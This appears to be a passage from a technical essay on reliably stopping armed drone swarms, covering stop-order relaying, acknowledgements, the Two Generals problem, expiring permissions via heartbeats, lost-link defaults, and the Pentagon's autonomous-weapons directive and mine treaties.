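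Moving units can carry an order across such gaps. *Mobile Geometric Graphs, and Detection and Communication Problems in Mobile Wireless Networks* (2010) proves that, above a critical density, moving units quickly spread a message to everyone even if some are out of contact at any given moment. *Tight Bounds on Information Dissemination in Sparse Mobile Networks* (2011) finds that in sparser networks the delay depends mainly on how long units take to meet. Both studies assume that the units keep moving at random, but a drone that obeys a stop order by circling no longer travels into range of drones that have not received the order.

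### Why a stop order needs no vote

Each unit can obey a stop order without knowing what the others have done, so the order does not require the votes or auctions that some swarms use to make decisions. Receiving the order twice does no harm, and each unit can forward it unchanged.

If a partition splits the swarm, a stop order still works properly in both halves, as long as it reaches them. An order such as "four drones inspect the north road" may not, because the swarm has to choose which four. Eight drones may go if each half holds its own auction, and none will go if each half leaves the task to the other.

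*CC-OPI* (2026), a simulation study of drones delivering food and medical supplies after a disaster, deals with this kind of allocation problem. Up to 16 drones operate in a 10-by-10-kilometre area, with radios that reach only 250 metres. The researchers run standard allocation methods on this network and on one that links every drone to every other. With a 250-metre range, drones scattered at random would nearly always be out of contact with one another and could not agree on roles, though any drone that received a stop order could still obey it.

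Repeating some orders can do harm. According to Verbruggen, repeatedly telling a partly scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further, because each order's effect depends on what the units are doing when it arrives. "Hold fire," by contrast, has the same effect wherever a unit is.

Units need a way to tell which order is newer, because a delayed copy of an attack order may arrive after the stop order. At Xerox, every update carried a timestamp and a later one always replaced an earlier one, so all sites ended up with the same record regardless of the sequence in which messages arrived. A swarm can use the same rule, but a slow clock at the control station could give the stop order an earlier timestamp than the attack order it should cancel. A single operator can avoid this by numbering the orders. With several operators, a stop order could outrank all other orders until someone with authority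 lifts it.

Each drone should store the stop order rather than just erase the attack order. Otherwise, a drone that returns from behind the hill with the old attack order could pass it back to the others. Demers and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which old copies at other sites bring back an entry that one site has simply deleted. They solve it with a "death certificate", a dated record of the deletion that spreads like any other update and cancels old copies. Xerox's servers had to limit how long they kept death certificates to save space, but a drone can easily keep one short record until it lands.

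Designers can still accidentally require drones to agree with each other before they can carry out a stop order. If the order is to circle at different heights, the drones might have to negotiate their heights, so it is better to assign each drone a height before launch. In a swarm that decides by consensus, the software should act on a genuine stop order directly rather than put it to a vote.

### Forwarding before shutting down

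A relay that obeys too soon can cut off the units behind it. Suppose five drones form a chain over a ridge and the operator orders them all to land. If the first drone lands as soon as it receives the order, it may lose radio contact with the second before passing the order on, and the other four would then fly on. Units therefore have to forward the order before they obey it.

This rule should apply only to actions that take a unit out of the network, such as landing or cutting power. A diving drone that transmits for 0.4 seconds before pulling up might pass its commitment point. It should pull up at once, forward the order while circling, and then land.

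Forwarding the stop order once may not be enough. If the chain has five links, counting the one from the operator, and each transmission has a 0.95 chance of success, an order sent once over each link reaches the last drone about 77 per cent of the time. Sending it three times over each link raises that to more than 99.9 per cent.

Landing the farthest drone first and the one nearest the operator last is safer still. The nearer drones then have to wait for confirmation from the drones farther out, and they need a time limit, because a drone with two minutes of battery left has to land whether or not confirmation has arrived.

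A failed relay can cut off the robots that depend on it. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) shut down some of the robots in a laboratory swarm of quadcopters and small wheeled robots. The rest stayed connected when wheeled robots failed, but when a quadcopter failed, it landed on the spot and some of the wheeled robots that received their instructions through it lost contact with the main group.

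### Experiments with self-organising hierarchies

Those shutdowns were part of a larger set of experiments on hierarchies that the robots themselves build and repair. Each robot in Zhu and colleagues' design starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. When two groups meet, one can recruit the other, and they merge under a single brain. The brain sends instructions only to the robots directly below it, and they pass the instructions down. Sensor data travels up the hierarchy. Two robots can communicate only if one is in the other's field of view. The researchers used up to 12 real robots and simulated up to 250.

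In one set of simulations, 65 robots lost all wireless communication for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds, with 50 trials for each duration. In every trial, the hierarchy formed again and the swarm continued its mission. The swarm never left more than three robots behind, less than 5 per cent of the total.

Nobody sent a stop order in these trials, but the results suggest how one might fare. An order sent once during the outage would have reached no robots, so the operator would have had to repeat it after the links returned. It could then have reached at least 62 of the 65 robots through the rebuilt hierarchy. That is about 95 per cent, the same as for the single broadcast in the earlier example, but here further repeats would not reach the rest, because they were no longer part of the hierarchy. Zhu and colleagues think more robots would have stayed in the swarm if they had been allowed to search for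 one another.

Swarm size caused more trouble than the outages did. In separate simulations, scattered robots had to form a single hierarchy within a time limit. Swarms of up to 125 robots always succeeded. About 5 per cent of trials ran out of time with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20 per cent did with 220 to 250. The message load on each robot almost levelled off once swarms reached around 50 robots, because each robot communicates only with those nearby. These trials tested forming a hierarchy, which is harder than sending one order through an existing one.

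If the brain, the robot leading the swarm, fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same mission goals. In other trials, each of the 65 robots had a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing, and the survivors reorganised and carried on, even when the brain was one of the robots that failed. Destroying or switching off the brain would therefore not stop such a swarm. If the brain failed after receiving a stop order but before forwarding it, its replacement would continue the old mission, so the operator should send the order to several robots at once.

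## What the operator can know before and after the order

An operator has to notice that a swarm is misbehaving before sending a stop order, and afterwards has to find out which units have stopped. Both depend on reports from the units, which travel over the same unreliable links as the order.

### Why misbehaviour is hard to see

Walker (2017) reports in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* that radio bandwidth is often too limited for live updates on every robot, so the operator has to rely on a summary. In Walker's simulations of 256 robots, sending every position takes 512 numbers per update, while sending the swarm's centre and outline takes 34. The summary omits detail about individual robots, so if 3 drones in 100 begin to follow civilian lorries, the outline may not change.

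Reports are also out of date when they arrive. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated ground robots around a field containing 40 targets. People found an average of 19.9 targets without delay and 16.7 when orders and reports were each delayed by 10 seconds. A display that projected each robot's position forward from its speed and heading raised the average under delay to 18.9, not significantly different from the result without delay.

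That projection works as long as each robot carries on as before. If a drone turns towards a bus, the display keeps showing it on its old course until a new report arrives. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 200 metres in ten seconds.

People can also see order where there is little or none. In an online experiment by Walker, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots and judged whether the robots were gathering, travelling together, scattering or showing no organised behaviour. In every video, some robots ignored the others and moved at random, and their share rose after a correct answer and fell after a wrong one. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots moved at random. They were worse at recognising videos in which every robot did so, though the comparison is rough because only the other videos changed in difficulty. Walker,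 Lewis and Sycara (2016) likewise report in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* that people recognised all three behaviours well and found gathering the easiest.

A swarm could therefore look orderly on a screen while most of its units are out of control. The effect may be weaker in a small swarm, since 15 per cent of 2,048 robots would appear as about 300 moving dots, compared with only 15 for a swarm of 100 drones.

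Predicting where a swarm will go is harder than recognising what it is doing. Walker asked 26 people to draw the area that 256 robots would occupy at the end of a 30-second trial. The score was the overlap between the drawn area and the true one, divided by the total area the two covered. People scored 50.5 per cent when they saw every robot and 51.2 per cent when they saw only the centre and outline. When the robots were travelling together, predictions made in the first half of the trial scored 25 per cent. An operator who waits for a reliable prediction that a swarm is heading for a village may have little time left to stop it.

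Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, also found that the summary was as good as full information. A summary may be better for some tasks. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared two displays of four groups of 200 simulated drones, with 28 people using each. One display showed every drone, and the other showed one icon per group. During the task, the researchers asked questions such as which groups were investigating a particular target. People who saw every drone answered 65.3 per cent correctly, and those who saw the icons answered 89.9 per cent correctly. The researchers tested the two displays at different universities, so some of the gap may have other causes.

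These results favour summaries for understanding the group, but neither Walker nor Roundtree and colleagues asked people to find a few faulty robots. A drone that mistakes a bus for a military lorry may fly normally, so a display of every drone's position would not reveal the error. The operator would need to see what the drone has identified as its target.

No one can watch a hundred video feeds at once, so software has to choose what to show. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes a queue that ranks images by how much new ground they cover. It reduced six 15-minute videos to ten still images that covered 70 per cent of the area, and operators made fewer errors. For a weapon, the other 30 per cent matters too, and it would make more sense for the queue to show images of doubtful targets first.

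Alarms can also help. In another experiment that Sycara describes, operators searched for disaster victims while looking after several robots. They did best with a panel listing all the robots that had reported faults, less well with software that directed them to one robot at a time, and worst with no help. However, such a panel depends on robots detecting their own faults, and a drone that misclassifies a bus as a lorry with high confidence would not report one.

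### When waiting before an order helps

Even an operator who sees the problem at once may get a better result by waiting. After an order, a swarm may need time to settle, and a new order that arrives too soon can disrupt that process. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this effect.

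The experiment with 40 ground robots shows how this happens. When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot set off on a slightly wrong heading because of errors in its sense of direction. Every two seconds, it averaged its heading with those of its neighbours, until all the robots in a connected group were moving the same way. If the operator gave another order before then, the errors returned.

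With the delay, people sent about 18 orders per trial instead of 28, and their swarms stayed better connected. But they found fewer targets, so the experiment is better evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together than that it improves the overall result.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined the idea and proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems, a standard mathematical model of how a group's state changes over time. A swarm that is still moving into one formation may pass close to the shape the operator wants next, so an order at that moment can get it there sooner than an earlier order would. In one of Sycara's examples, the best time to order a new formation was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the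 goal, while a later order brought them all there.

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people learned to approximate the best moment to change the robots' formation, and that displays showing how close the robots were to agreement could improve people's performance.

Whether these findings apply to a stop order depends on the end state and on what counts as a good result. In these studies, a good result meant finding more targets or reaching a new formation sooner, whereas for a stop order it means less harm before the units stop. A drone can hold its fire whatever its neighbours are doing, so waiting for the swarm to settle gains nothing and may allow more attacks. In the convoy example, a three-second wait raised the number of strikes from four to seven.

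End states that involve moving as a group are different, because an order to return could split a swarm that is halfway through a turn. The operator should therefore immediately order the units to hold fire, then give the movement order once the swarm has settled, if the units have enough battery life left.

This conclusion follows from how the orders work, but there is no direct evidence for it. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues gave their participants a command that stopped the robots' motors, but their results cover only the orders for direction and spacing. Training also carries a risk, because operators who have learned that a swarm looks ragged after an order and then recovers may wait too long when a real malfunction makes it look ragged.

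### Acknowledgements and silence

An acknowledgement is a short message in which a unit confirms that it has received an order, started carrying it out, or reached its end state. A drone may correctly confirm that it received the order and then fail to hold its fire because its software has frozen. The operator therefore needs each drone to report its end state, along with its position and remaining battery life.

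Collecting replies can take much longer than sending the order. One broadcast can reach a hundred drones in 0.4 seconds, but a hundred replies that take turns on the same channel need 40 seconds. Leaders can shorten the collection time by combining their followers' replies, or drones can pass round a shared list with one bit for each unit, which takes 13 bytes for a hundred drones. Either way, the software must count distinct drones rather than messages, or a reply that arrives by two routes will count as two stopped drones.

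When a drone doesn't reply, it may have been destroyed, it may be out of range, or it may have received the order and be disobeying it. It may also have landed and switched off its radio as instructed, or its reply may have been lost. The operator can't tell these cases apart from the silence alone. A unit whose condition the operator doesn't know is an unaccounted unit. It isn't necessarily a missed unit, which is one that didn't receive the order or didn't act on it.

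Suppose each order and each reply has a 0.95 probability of arriving. The operator will hear from about 90 of 100 units. About half of the ten or so silent units never received the order. The rest received it and stopped, but their replies got lost.

Asking again helps the operator distinguish random message loss from other causes. If every failure is independent, only about one unit will still be silent after two rounds, and there is a 91 per cent chance that none will be after three. If nine units are silent after three rounds, something more persistent, such as a hill, jamming or the loss of the drones, is almost certainly responsible.

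A slow reply can also be a warning. In *Agent swarms*, Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023) simulated 20 units that had to transmit as little as possible to avoid detection. Each message included the time since its sender had last heard from the recipient, which let the recipient calculate the round-trip time for a message and its reply. Units stopped messaging partners whose round-trip time was too long. This avoided many wasted transmissions without much loss of performance in the medium term.

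However, the filter never restored a dropped link, so over time units also dropped good links after a run of bad luck. Sending occasional messages to random partners slowed the losses but did not end them.

A long round-trip time is a reasonable trigger for marking a drone as unaccounted for, but it only tests the link, which fails both when a drone is destroyed and when a working drone is behind a hill. After a stop order, the operator should call a silent drone more often and by other routes, which is the opposite of the response in Kinsler and colleagues' simulation.

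### What no exchange of messages can guarantee

More acknowledgements can't remove all doubt. The standard illustration is the Two Generals problem, which Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described in 1975 as a story about gangsters and Jim Gray retold with generals in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

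The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but now doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. A confirmation of the confirmation leaves the first general with the same doubt. The proof that no cleverer scheme can succeed has four steps:

1. Suppose a scheme guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. Of all the exchanges that end in an attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages.
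2. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so will attack either way.
3. Because the scheme guarantees a joint attack, the other general must also attack even if the last message never arrives.
4. The same attack would therefore happen with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the first step.

The only remaining possibility is an attack that requires no messages to be delivered, but then the second general would have to attack without having heard of the plan.

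*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that the generals need common knowledge to guarantee a joint attack. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The paper also proves that messages cannot create common knowledge if any of them might fail to arrive. Each delivered message adds only one more level of "knows that the other knows", so no finite number of messages is enough.

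When units have to agree on an action over unreliable links, these results rule out a guarantee that they will either act together or not act at all. For example, two drones carrying a heavy load cannot be guaranteed to release it together if they have to arrange the moment by radio. Most stop orders don't need this guarantee, because each drone can obey on its own.

The operator doesn't need common knowledge either. If a drone's report that it is holding fire gets through, and the report is genuine and correct, the operator knows that the drone has stopped, whether or not the drone knows that its report arrived. The number of confirmed drones rises with every report, though it may never reach a hundred.

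The problem returns if a drone has to confirm the order before it switches off its radio. The drone cannot verify that its last message arrived, and if it kept transmitting until it could, it would run out of battery. A practical rule is for the drone to repeat its report until it receives an answer or a set time passes, and then switch off.

### Establishing that all activity has ceased

Asking every unit once whether it is idle can give the wrong answer even if every reply arrives and was true when sent. Suppose drone A reports that it is idle. Drone B, which is still tracking a lorry, then passes the target to A and reports that it is idle too. The operator now has two idle reports, but A is on its way to attack. Computer scientists use the term "termination detection" for establishing that all activity in a distributed system has stopped.

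Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, showed how to detect when work that starts at one point and spreads by messages has finished. When a message sets an idle unit to work, the sender becomes that unit's parent. Units must acknowledge every message, but a unit doesn't acknowledge the one that set it to work until it has finished its own work and received acknowledgements for every message it has sent.

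If an operator gives a task to a leader, and the leader passes parts of it to A and B, the leader cannot acknowledge the operator until both have acknowledged the leader. If B hands its target to A, B has to wait for A's acknowledgement before sending its own. The operator therefore receives the final acknowledgement only when no unit is still working and no task is in transit.

The method assumes that messages always arrive, that units do not fail, and that an idle unit starts work only when it receives a message. All three assumptions can fail in combat. If an acknowledgement is lost or a drone crashes, the operator waits forever, which is safer than concluding too early that the swarm is idle. A time limit ends the wait, but the operator is then assuming, without proof, that the silent drone has stopped. If idle drones can start attacks based on their own sensor readings, the operator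 can also conclude that the swarm is idle just before it attacks.

A well-designed stop order makes the problem easier. Each drone that stores the order refuses new tasks and ignores new targets until someone lifts it. B therefore cannot set A to work again once A has stopped, and the operator can collect the reports in any sequence and add them up. The operator still cannot tell whether a silent drone has stopped.

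A unit that has stopped moving may not be obeying a stop order. *Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior* (2019) distinguishes termination, which is expected, from deadlock, in which robots block one another and cannot make progress. In one example, a robot waiting to enter a room is stuck only because a line of other robots keeps passing through. A ground vehicle in that position looks stopped on a map, but it will drive on as soon as the way is clear. A status report should therefore state both whether the unit is moving and whether it is obeying a stop order.

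### Nine silent drones

In the convoy example, the order left 91 of 100 drones circling. Over perfect links, the operator would hear from all 91, and the nine silent drones would be the five already spent and the four that hit their targets. Over real links, the same count could have a different explanation. Suppose 91 drones confirm that they are holding fire, nine stay silent through three rounds of calls, and the operator checks each silent drone's records.

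| Silent drones | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Before the order, other drones filmed them crashing or exploding | Lost before the order |
| 2 | They were less than three seconds from impact when the order went out, and a camera recorded both explosions | Past their commitment point |
| 2 | They last reported from behind a ridge, with ten minutes of battery life left | Unaccounted, and probably did not hear the order |
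| 1 | It last reported from open ground in clear view of the transmitter, with three minutes of battery life left | Unaccounted, possibly with a broken radio |

The records account for all but three of the nine silent drones. This works only if drones are recorded as lost on evidence other than silence. If silence alone were enough, all nine would count as lost, including any still attacking.

A drone's last known position shows where to look, but it quickly becomes less useful. At 20 metres per second, a drone can be anywhere within 600 metres of that position after 30 seconds, an area of about 1 square kilometre. After five minutes, the radius is 6 kilometres and the area about 113 square kilometres. The operator should start searching at once by sending a circling drone over the ridge to repeat the order and look for the two that were behind it. If those two received the order, they should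 still be circling near where they last reported.

Battery life limits the drone over open ground to about three more minutes of flight and the other two to ten, plus a margin for error in the battery estimates. After that, all three must be down, but up to three live warheads may be lying on the ground. Each of the two from behind the ridge could be up to 12 kilometres from its last reported position.

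An accurate status display would show 91 drones confirmed as stopped, 6 destroyed or spent, and 3 unaccounted for. Showing the swarm as "stopped" would hide the three that might still attack, and showing it as "91 per cent stopped" would suggest that nine might. When the batteries run out, the operator could move the three to a list of possible unexploded weapons. Designers can shorten the time in which missing drones might attack by making each drone's permission to attack expire well before its battery runs out.

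## Units that never receive the order

The two drones behind the ridge may still attack because no order to stop has reached them. Designers can instead make a drone stop attacking unless it has recently received a message allowing it to continue. Such a drone has expiring authority, which is permission to act that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. The operator can then stop a drone that no message can reach by not renewing its permission.

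Letting each unit's authority expire also works on units that never receive the stop order, but it may take a minute. The order is still worth sending because it takes effect within about a second on the units it reaches.

### From permission to lapse

Suppose the operator of the hundred drones sets a limit of 60 seconds. The scheme has five steps:

1. Before launch, the operator grants each drone permission to attack, valid for 60 seconds at a time.
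2. Every five seconds, the control station broadcasts a heartbeat, a short message that shows the permission is still live.
3. A timer on each drone counts down from 60 seconds, and each heartbeat resets it.
4. If the timer reaches zero, the permission lapses. The drone drops its target and accepts no new one.
5. The drone enters the end state its designers chose for this case, such as circling with its fire held.

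To stop the swarm, the operator broadcasts the stop order and ends the heartbeats. If the heartbeats continued, a drone that missed the order could receive the next heartbeat and keep attacking.

The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which proposed it for computer networks where workstations keep local copies of files held on a central server. A local copy saves time but goes out of date when someone changes the original, so the server issues each copy with a lease, which gives the holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time".

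In one example, a workstation holds a 10-second lease on a program file. It can use its copy without checking with the server until the lease runs out, and then it has to contact the server again. If someone tries to install a new version in the meantime, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then installs the new version, so nobody has to find out whether the workstation crashed or a cable broke.

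The same reasoning helps with silent drones. In the convoy example, the operator had to treat three drones as possible attackers for up to ten minutes, until their batteries ran out. With a 60-second limit, all three would have lost their permission to attack about a minute after the last heartbeat, whether they were behind a ridge or had a broken radio. They would still be missing, and their warheads might still be live.

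One message can renew many permissions. For files that almost every workstation uses, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server regularly broadcast a single renewal for a whole group of files. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next renewal and waits for the current lease to expire. The server doesn't need a list of leaseholders, and it avoids receiving many replies at once. A swarm's operator could renew the permissions of a hundred drones with one heartbeat, or leave out one type of attack and let that permission lapse.

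### Passing heartbeats through a swarm

A lease is shorter for its holder than for the server, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Simplifying Gray and Cheriton's formula, if the server grants a term t, the message takes d seconds and the clocks may differ by ε seconds, the holder can safely use

max(0, t − d − ε).

With t = 60 seconds, a delay of 0.4 seconds and a clock allowance of 0.5 seconds, a drone has 59.1 seconds. If the heartbeat takes 4 seconds to pass through ten hops, the drone has 55.5 seconds.

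The countdown therefore has to run from the moment the operator sends the heartbeat. If it ran from arrival, a heartbeat that took 20 seconds to pass through the swarm would keep a drone active for up to 80 seconds after the operator sent it. A squad that had lost contact could also pass the same old heartbeat around and stay active indefinitely. To prevent this, each relay can subtract the time it held the message from the countdown, or each heartbeat can carry an expiry time if the clocks agree closely enough.

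For the same reason, only the operator should be able to create a heartbeat. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a swarm that lost its leader replaced it with another leader that had the same mission goals. If leaders could renew their followers' permission, such a swarm could go on attacking after losing its operator. A leader should be able to pass on only the time remaining on its own permission.

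Relaying also uses radio time. At 0.4 seconds per transmission, one direct broadcast every five seconds occupies 8 per cent of a channel's time. If all hundred drones took turns forwarding each heartbeat, one round would last about 40 seconds. If only ten leaders forwarded it, a round would take 4.4 seconds, leaving little of the five-second interval for other messages. A swarm that depends on relays needs shorter messages, a separate radio or less frequent heartbeats.

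### Clocks and obedient software

Leases remain safe when messages disappear, the network splits or machines crash, but Gray and Cheriton warn that they depend on accurate clocks. If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may keep using a lease after the server considers it expired. The opposite errors only end leases early and create extra traffic.

Small clock errors matter little for a drone. If the clock runs 1 per cent slow, a 60-second permission lasts 60.6 seconds, and a drone flying at 18 metres per second covers an extra 11 metres. The operator can allow for this by waiting a few seconds beyond the limit before counting a silent drone as unable to attack. But if the clock freezes, the permission never lapses, and the operator has no sign that anything is wrong.

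A lease also works only if the drone's software enforces its timer, and a program that has frozen or contains a bug may not. Since the drones in a swarm often run the same software, one bug could disable the timer on all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A separate circuit that checks the heartbeats itself and disconnects the weapon when they stop would offer some protection, as long as it doesn't rely on the same clock or code.

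### How long permission should last

A shorter limit makes a drone that missed the order stop sooner, but it tolerates a poor link less well. The table shows both effects for a drone flying at 18 metres per second, with a heartbeat every five seconds. The last two columns give the chance of losing every heartbeat in a given window, if losses are independent.

| Time limit | Heartbeats in the window | Farthest a missed drone can fly | Chance of lapse if half are lost | Chance of lapse if nine in ten are lost |
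|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 | 270 m | 12.5% | 73% |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 540 m | 1.6% | 53% |
| 60 seconds | 12 | 1,080 m | 0.02% | 28% |
| 2 minutes | 24 | 2,160 m | Less than 0.001% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 5,400 m | Practically zero | 0.2% |

With a 60-second limit, a drone that loses half its heartbeats would fly for more than 11 hours on average before missing twelve in a row and lapsing. In a swarm of a hundred such drones, however, one would lapse about every seven minutes. If nine in ten heartbeats are lost, the average drone lapses after about two minutes.

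In practice, heartbeats are lost several in a row. A drone that spends 70 seconds behind a hill will lapse even if it receives 95 per cent of heartbeats over the whole flight. All hundred drones will lapse together if the operator's transmitter fails or an enemy jams every heartbeat for a minute. A default that protects civilians can then make a commander lose the whole mission, and a time limit shorter than the jamming does not prevent this.

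Gray and Cheriton faced a milder version of the problem in file systems, where shorter leases reduced the delay after a failure but increased traffic. In their model of one file system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to check copies to a tenth of what it would be without leases, and brought the server's total load within 5 per cent of its level under permanent leases. They assumed that failures are too rare to affect the average, so their result gives no reason to think 10 seconds is right for a drone in combat.

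Even a well-chosen limit leaves time for harm. In the convoy example, 35 of the hundred drones were diving or on their way to a target when the order went out. If ten random drones had missed it, on average three or four of them would have been among those 35, and a minute may be long enough to finish an attack. Designers can reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for each action. Permission to attack could lapse after 15 seconds and permission to search after five minutes, while a drone could keep flying and relaying messages until its battery ran low.

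### What a unit does after losing its link

A unit has lost its link when it no longer receives signals from its operator, either directly or through other units. Designers have to choose in advance whether it will then stop, return, finish its task against an assigned target or continue searching.

A drone that stops by circling and holding its fire does the least immediate harm. But a drone circling behind a ridge may never regain contact, so it needs another end state before its battery runs out. A relay drone should stay in the air with its radio on for as long as it can, so that the drones that connect through it don't lose their links too.

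A drone that returns after losing contact moves closer to the operator's transmitter, so it may regain contact on the way. But it needs to navigate, possibly without satellite signals, and a single transmitter fault could send ninety armed drones back at once.

A drone that loses its data link and continues toward its assigned target will attack something a person chose, but nobody can call off the attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after the link failed, according to Tan. Little is likely to change if the link drops five seconds before impact, but the risk is greater if the drone still has twenty minutes to fly.

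In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks, even within the original area, because the operator approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes. An assigned target should therefore have its own expiry time, based on how quickly it could move or how soon civilians could arrive.

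Letting a drone keep searching for targets preserves the most military value under jamming, and some loitering munitions reportedly do this already. It also removes the protection of expiring authority, because the drone can choose a new target without a recent message. Its behaviour depends on its target recognition and on any limits the commander set before launch.

Different defaults can apply in different phases. A drone still searching for a target could hold its fire at once, while one already diving at a target an operator selected could finish its attack. In the few seconds after the commitment point, the choice of default makes no difference.

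### Limits that need no link

Some limits work without any contact with the operator. Each one bounds a different way in which a missed unit can go astray.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it still allows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Attacks long after the commander intended | Any attack before the deadline | A working clock |
| Area | Pursuit or drift into excluded places | An attack on the wrong target inside the area | Accurate navigation |
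| Fuel or battery | Endless flight | Anything until the energy runs out | The amount of energy on board |
| Number of attacks | Repeated strikes by one unit | A mistaken first strike | A reliable count |

A time limit also restricts how far a drone can travel, even if its navigation fails. A drone with 15 minutes left at 18 metres per second can travel at most about 16 kilometres. An area limit can be much tighter, but a drone that miscalculates its position may cross the boundary without detecting it. The drone should stay farther inside the boundary as its position becomes less certain, and hold its fire when it can no longer establish that it is inside.

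A limit on the number of attacks can matter for a reusable armed drone or for the swarm as a whole, but it adds nothing for a single loitering munition, which can explode only once. Suppose a commander permits the swarm ten strikes in total and the network splits in half. If each half keeps its own count, they may carry out twenty strikes between them. The commander can avoid this by allotting five strikes to each half before launch, though some will go unused if one half finds no targets.

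### Time, area and lost communications in the Pentagon's directive

US policy requires some of these limits. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required weapons to complete engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The directive set no corresponding limit on area.

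In 2023 the Department of Defense added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the limits in its directive on autonomous weapons. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

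The 2023 text also replaced "seek" with "obtain". The newer wording is clearer for a drone without a link, which can send a request but cannot obtain an answer, so it must end the engagement. Scharre points out that another requirement became weaker. The tests and training behind these limits once had to "ensure" that weapons met them, but now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

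Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected. A separate rule in the 2012 version required those on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they did not select and engage new targets by themselves. The 2023 version does not include this rule.

The removal of the old rule on lost links probably matters less than it seems. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as an autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless it qualified for another exemption. But the old rule dealt directly with what happens when a link fails, whereas the current classification depends on how the developer intends the weapon to function. Both versions allow a drone that loses its link to attack a target an operator has already selected.

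Under the 2012 rules, supervised autonomous weapons were exempt from senior review only if they defended a crewed base or platform and were located there. According to Scharre, this meant that people nearby could manually shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt networked defences located elsewhere, so if an operator loses the link, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

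Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, criticises the 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons for deleting several references to "loss of control". Many of these references in the 2012 text concerned unauthorised people gaining control, and the 2023 version still requires protection against interference by such people. The deletions therefore have little bearing on a drone that has simply lost contact with its operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) identifies a clearer gap: the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

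Gallego credits the directive with keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use", but the Department of Defense sets no maximum time or area and doesn't require a drone's permission to attack to end when it loses contact. A commander could authorise a swarm to attack for two hours across 500 square kilometres, and a drone could stay within both limits while out of contact the whole time. Outsiders also can't easily check how strict the limits are in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

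### The precedent of mines

The directive excludes mines, but treaties on mines set the kind of numerical limits that it lacks. The earliest, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, prohibits unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them no longer controls them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss.

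The one-hour rule is an early form of expiring authority, in which the countdown starts when control is lost. It would be a loose standard for a drone, because a drone flying at 18 metres per second covers about 65 kilometres in an hour, while a mine drifting at one knot travels less than 2.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically when an essential battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

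Of every 1,000 mines, the treaty allows up to 100 to survive the first deadline but only one to remain functional after the second, so if 100 survive, the backup has to disable at least 99. A drone could combine a permission timer with a battery limit in the same way, although the two would need to fail independently. The treaty's first threshold would be far too lenient for a swarm, because it would allow ten of a hundred drones to keep attacking after their permission should have lapsed.

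These are design standards, and mines may perform worse in the field than in tests. Suppose an army scatters 100,000 self-destructing mines with a tested failure rate of 1 in 10,000. About 10 should remain after the deadline. If clearance teams find 1,000 instead, the true failure rate is at least 1 per cent, a hundred times the tested rate.

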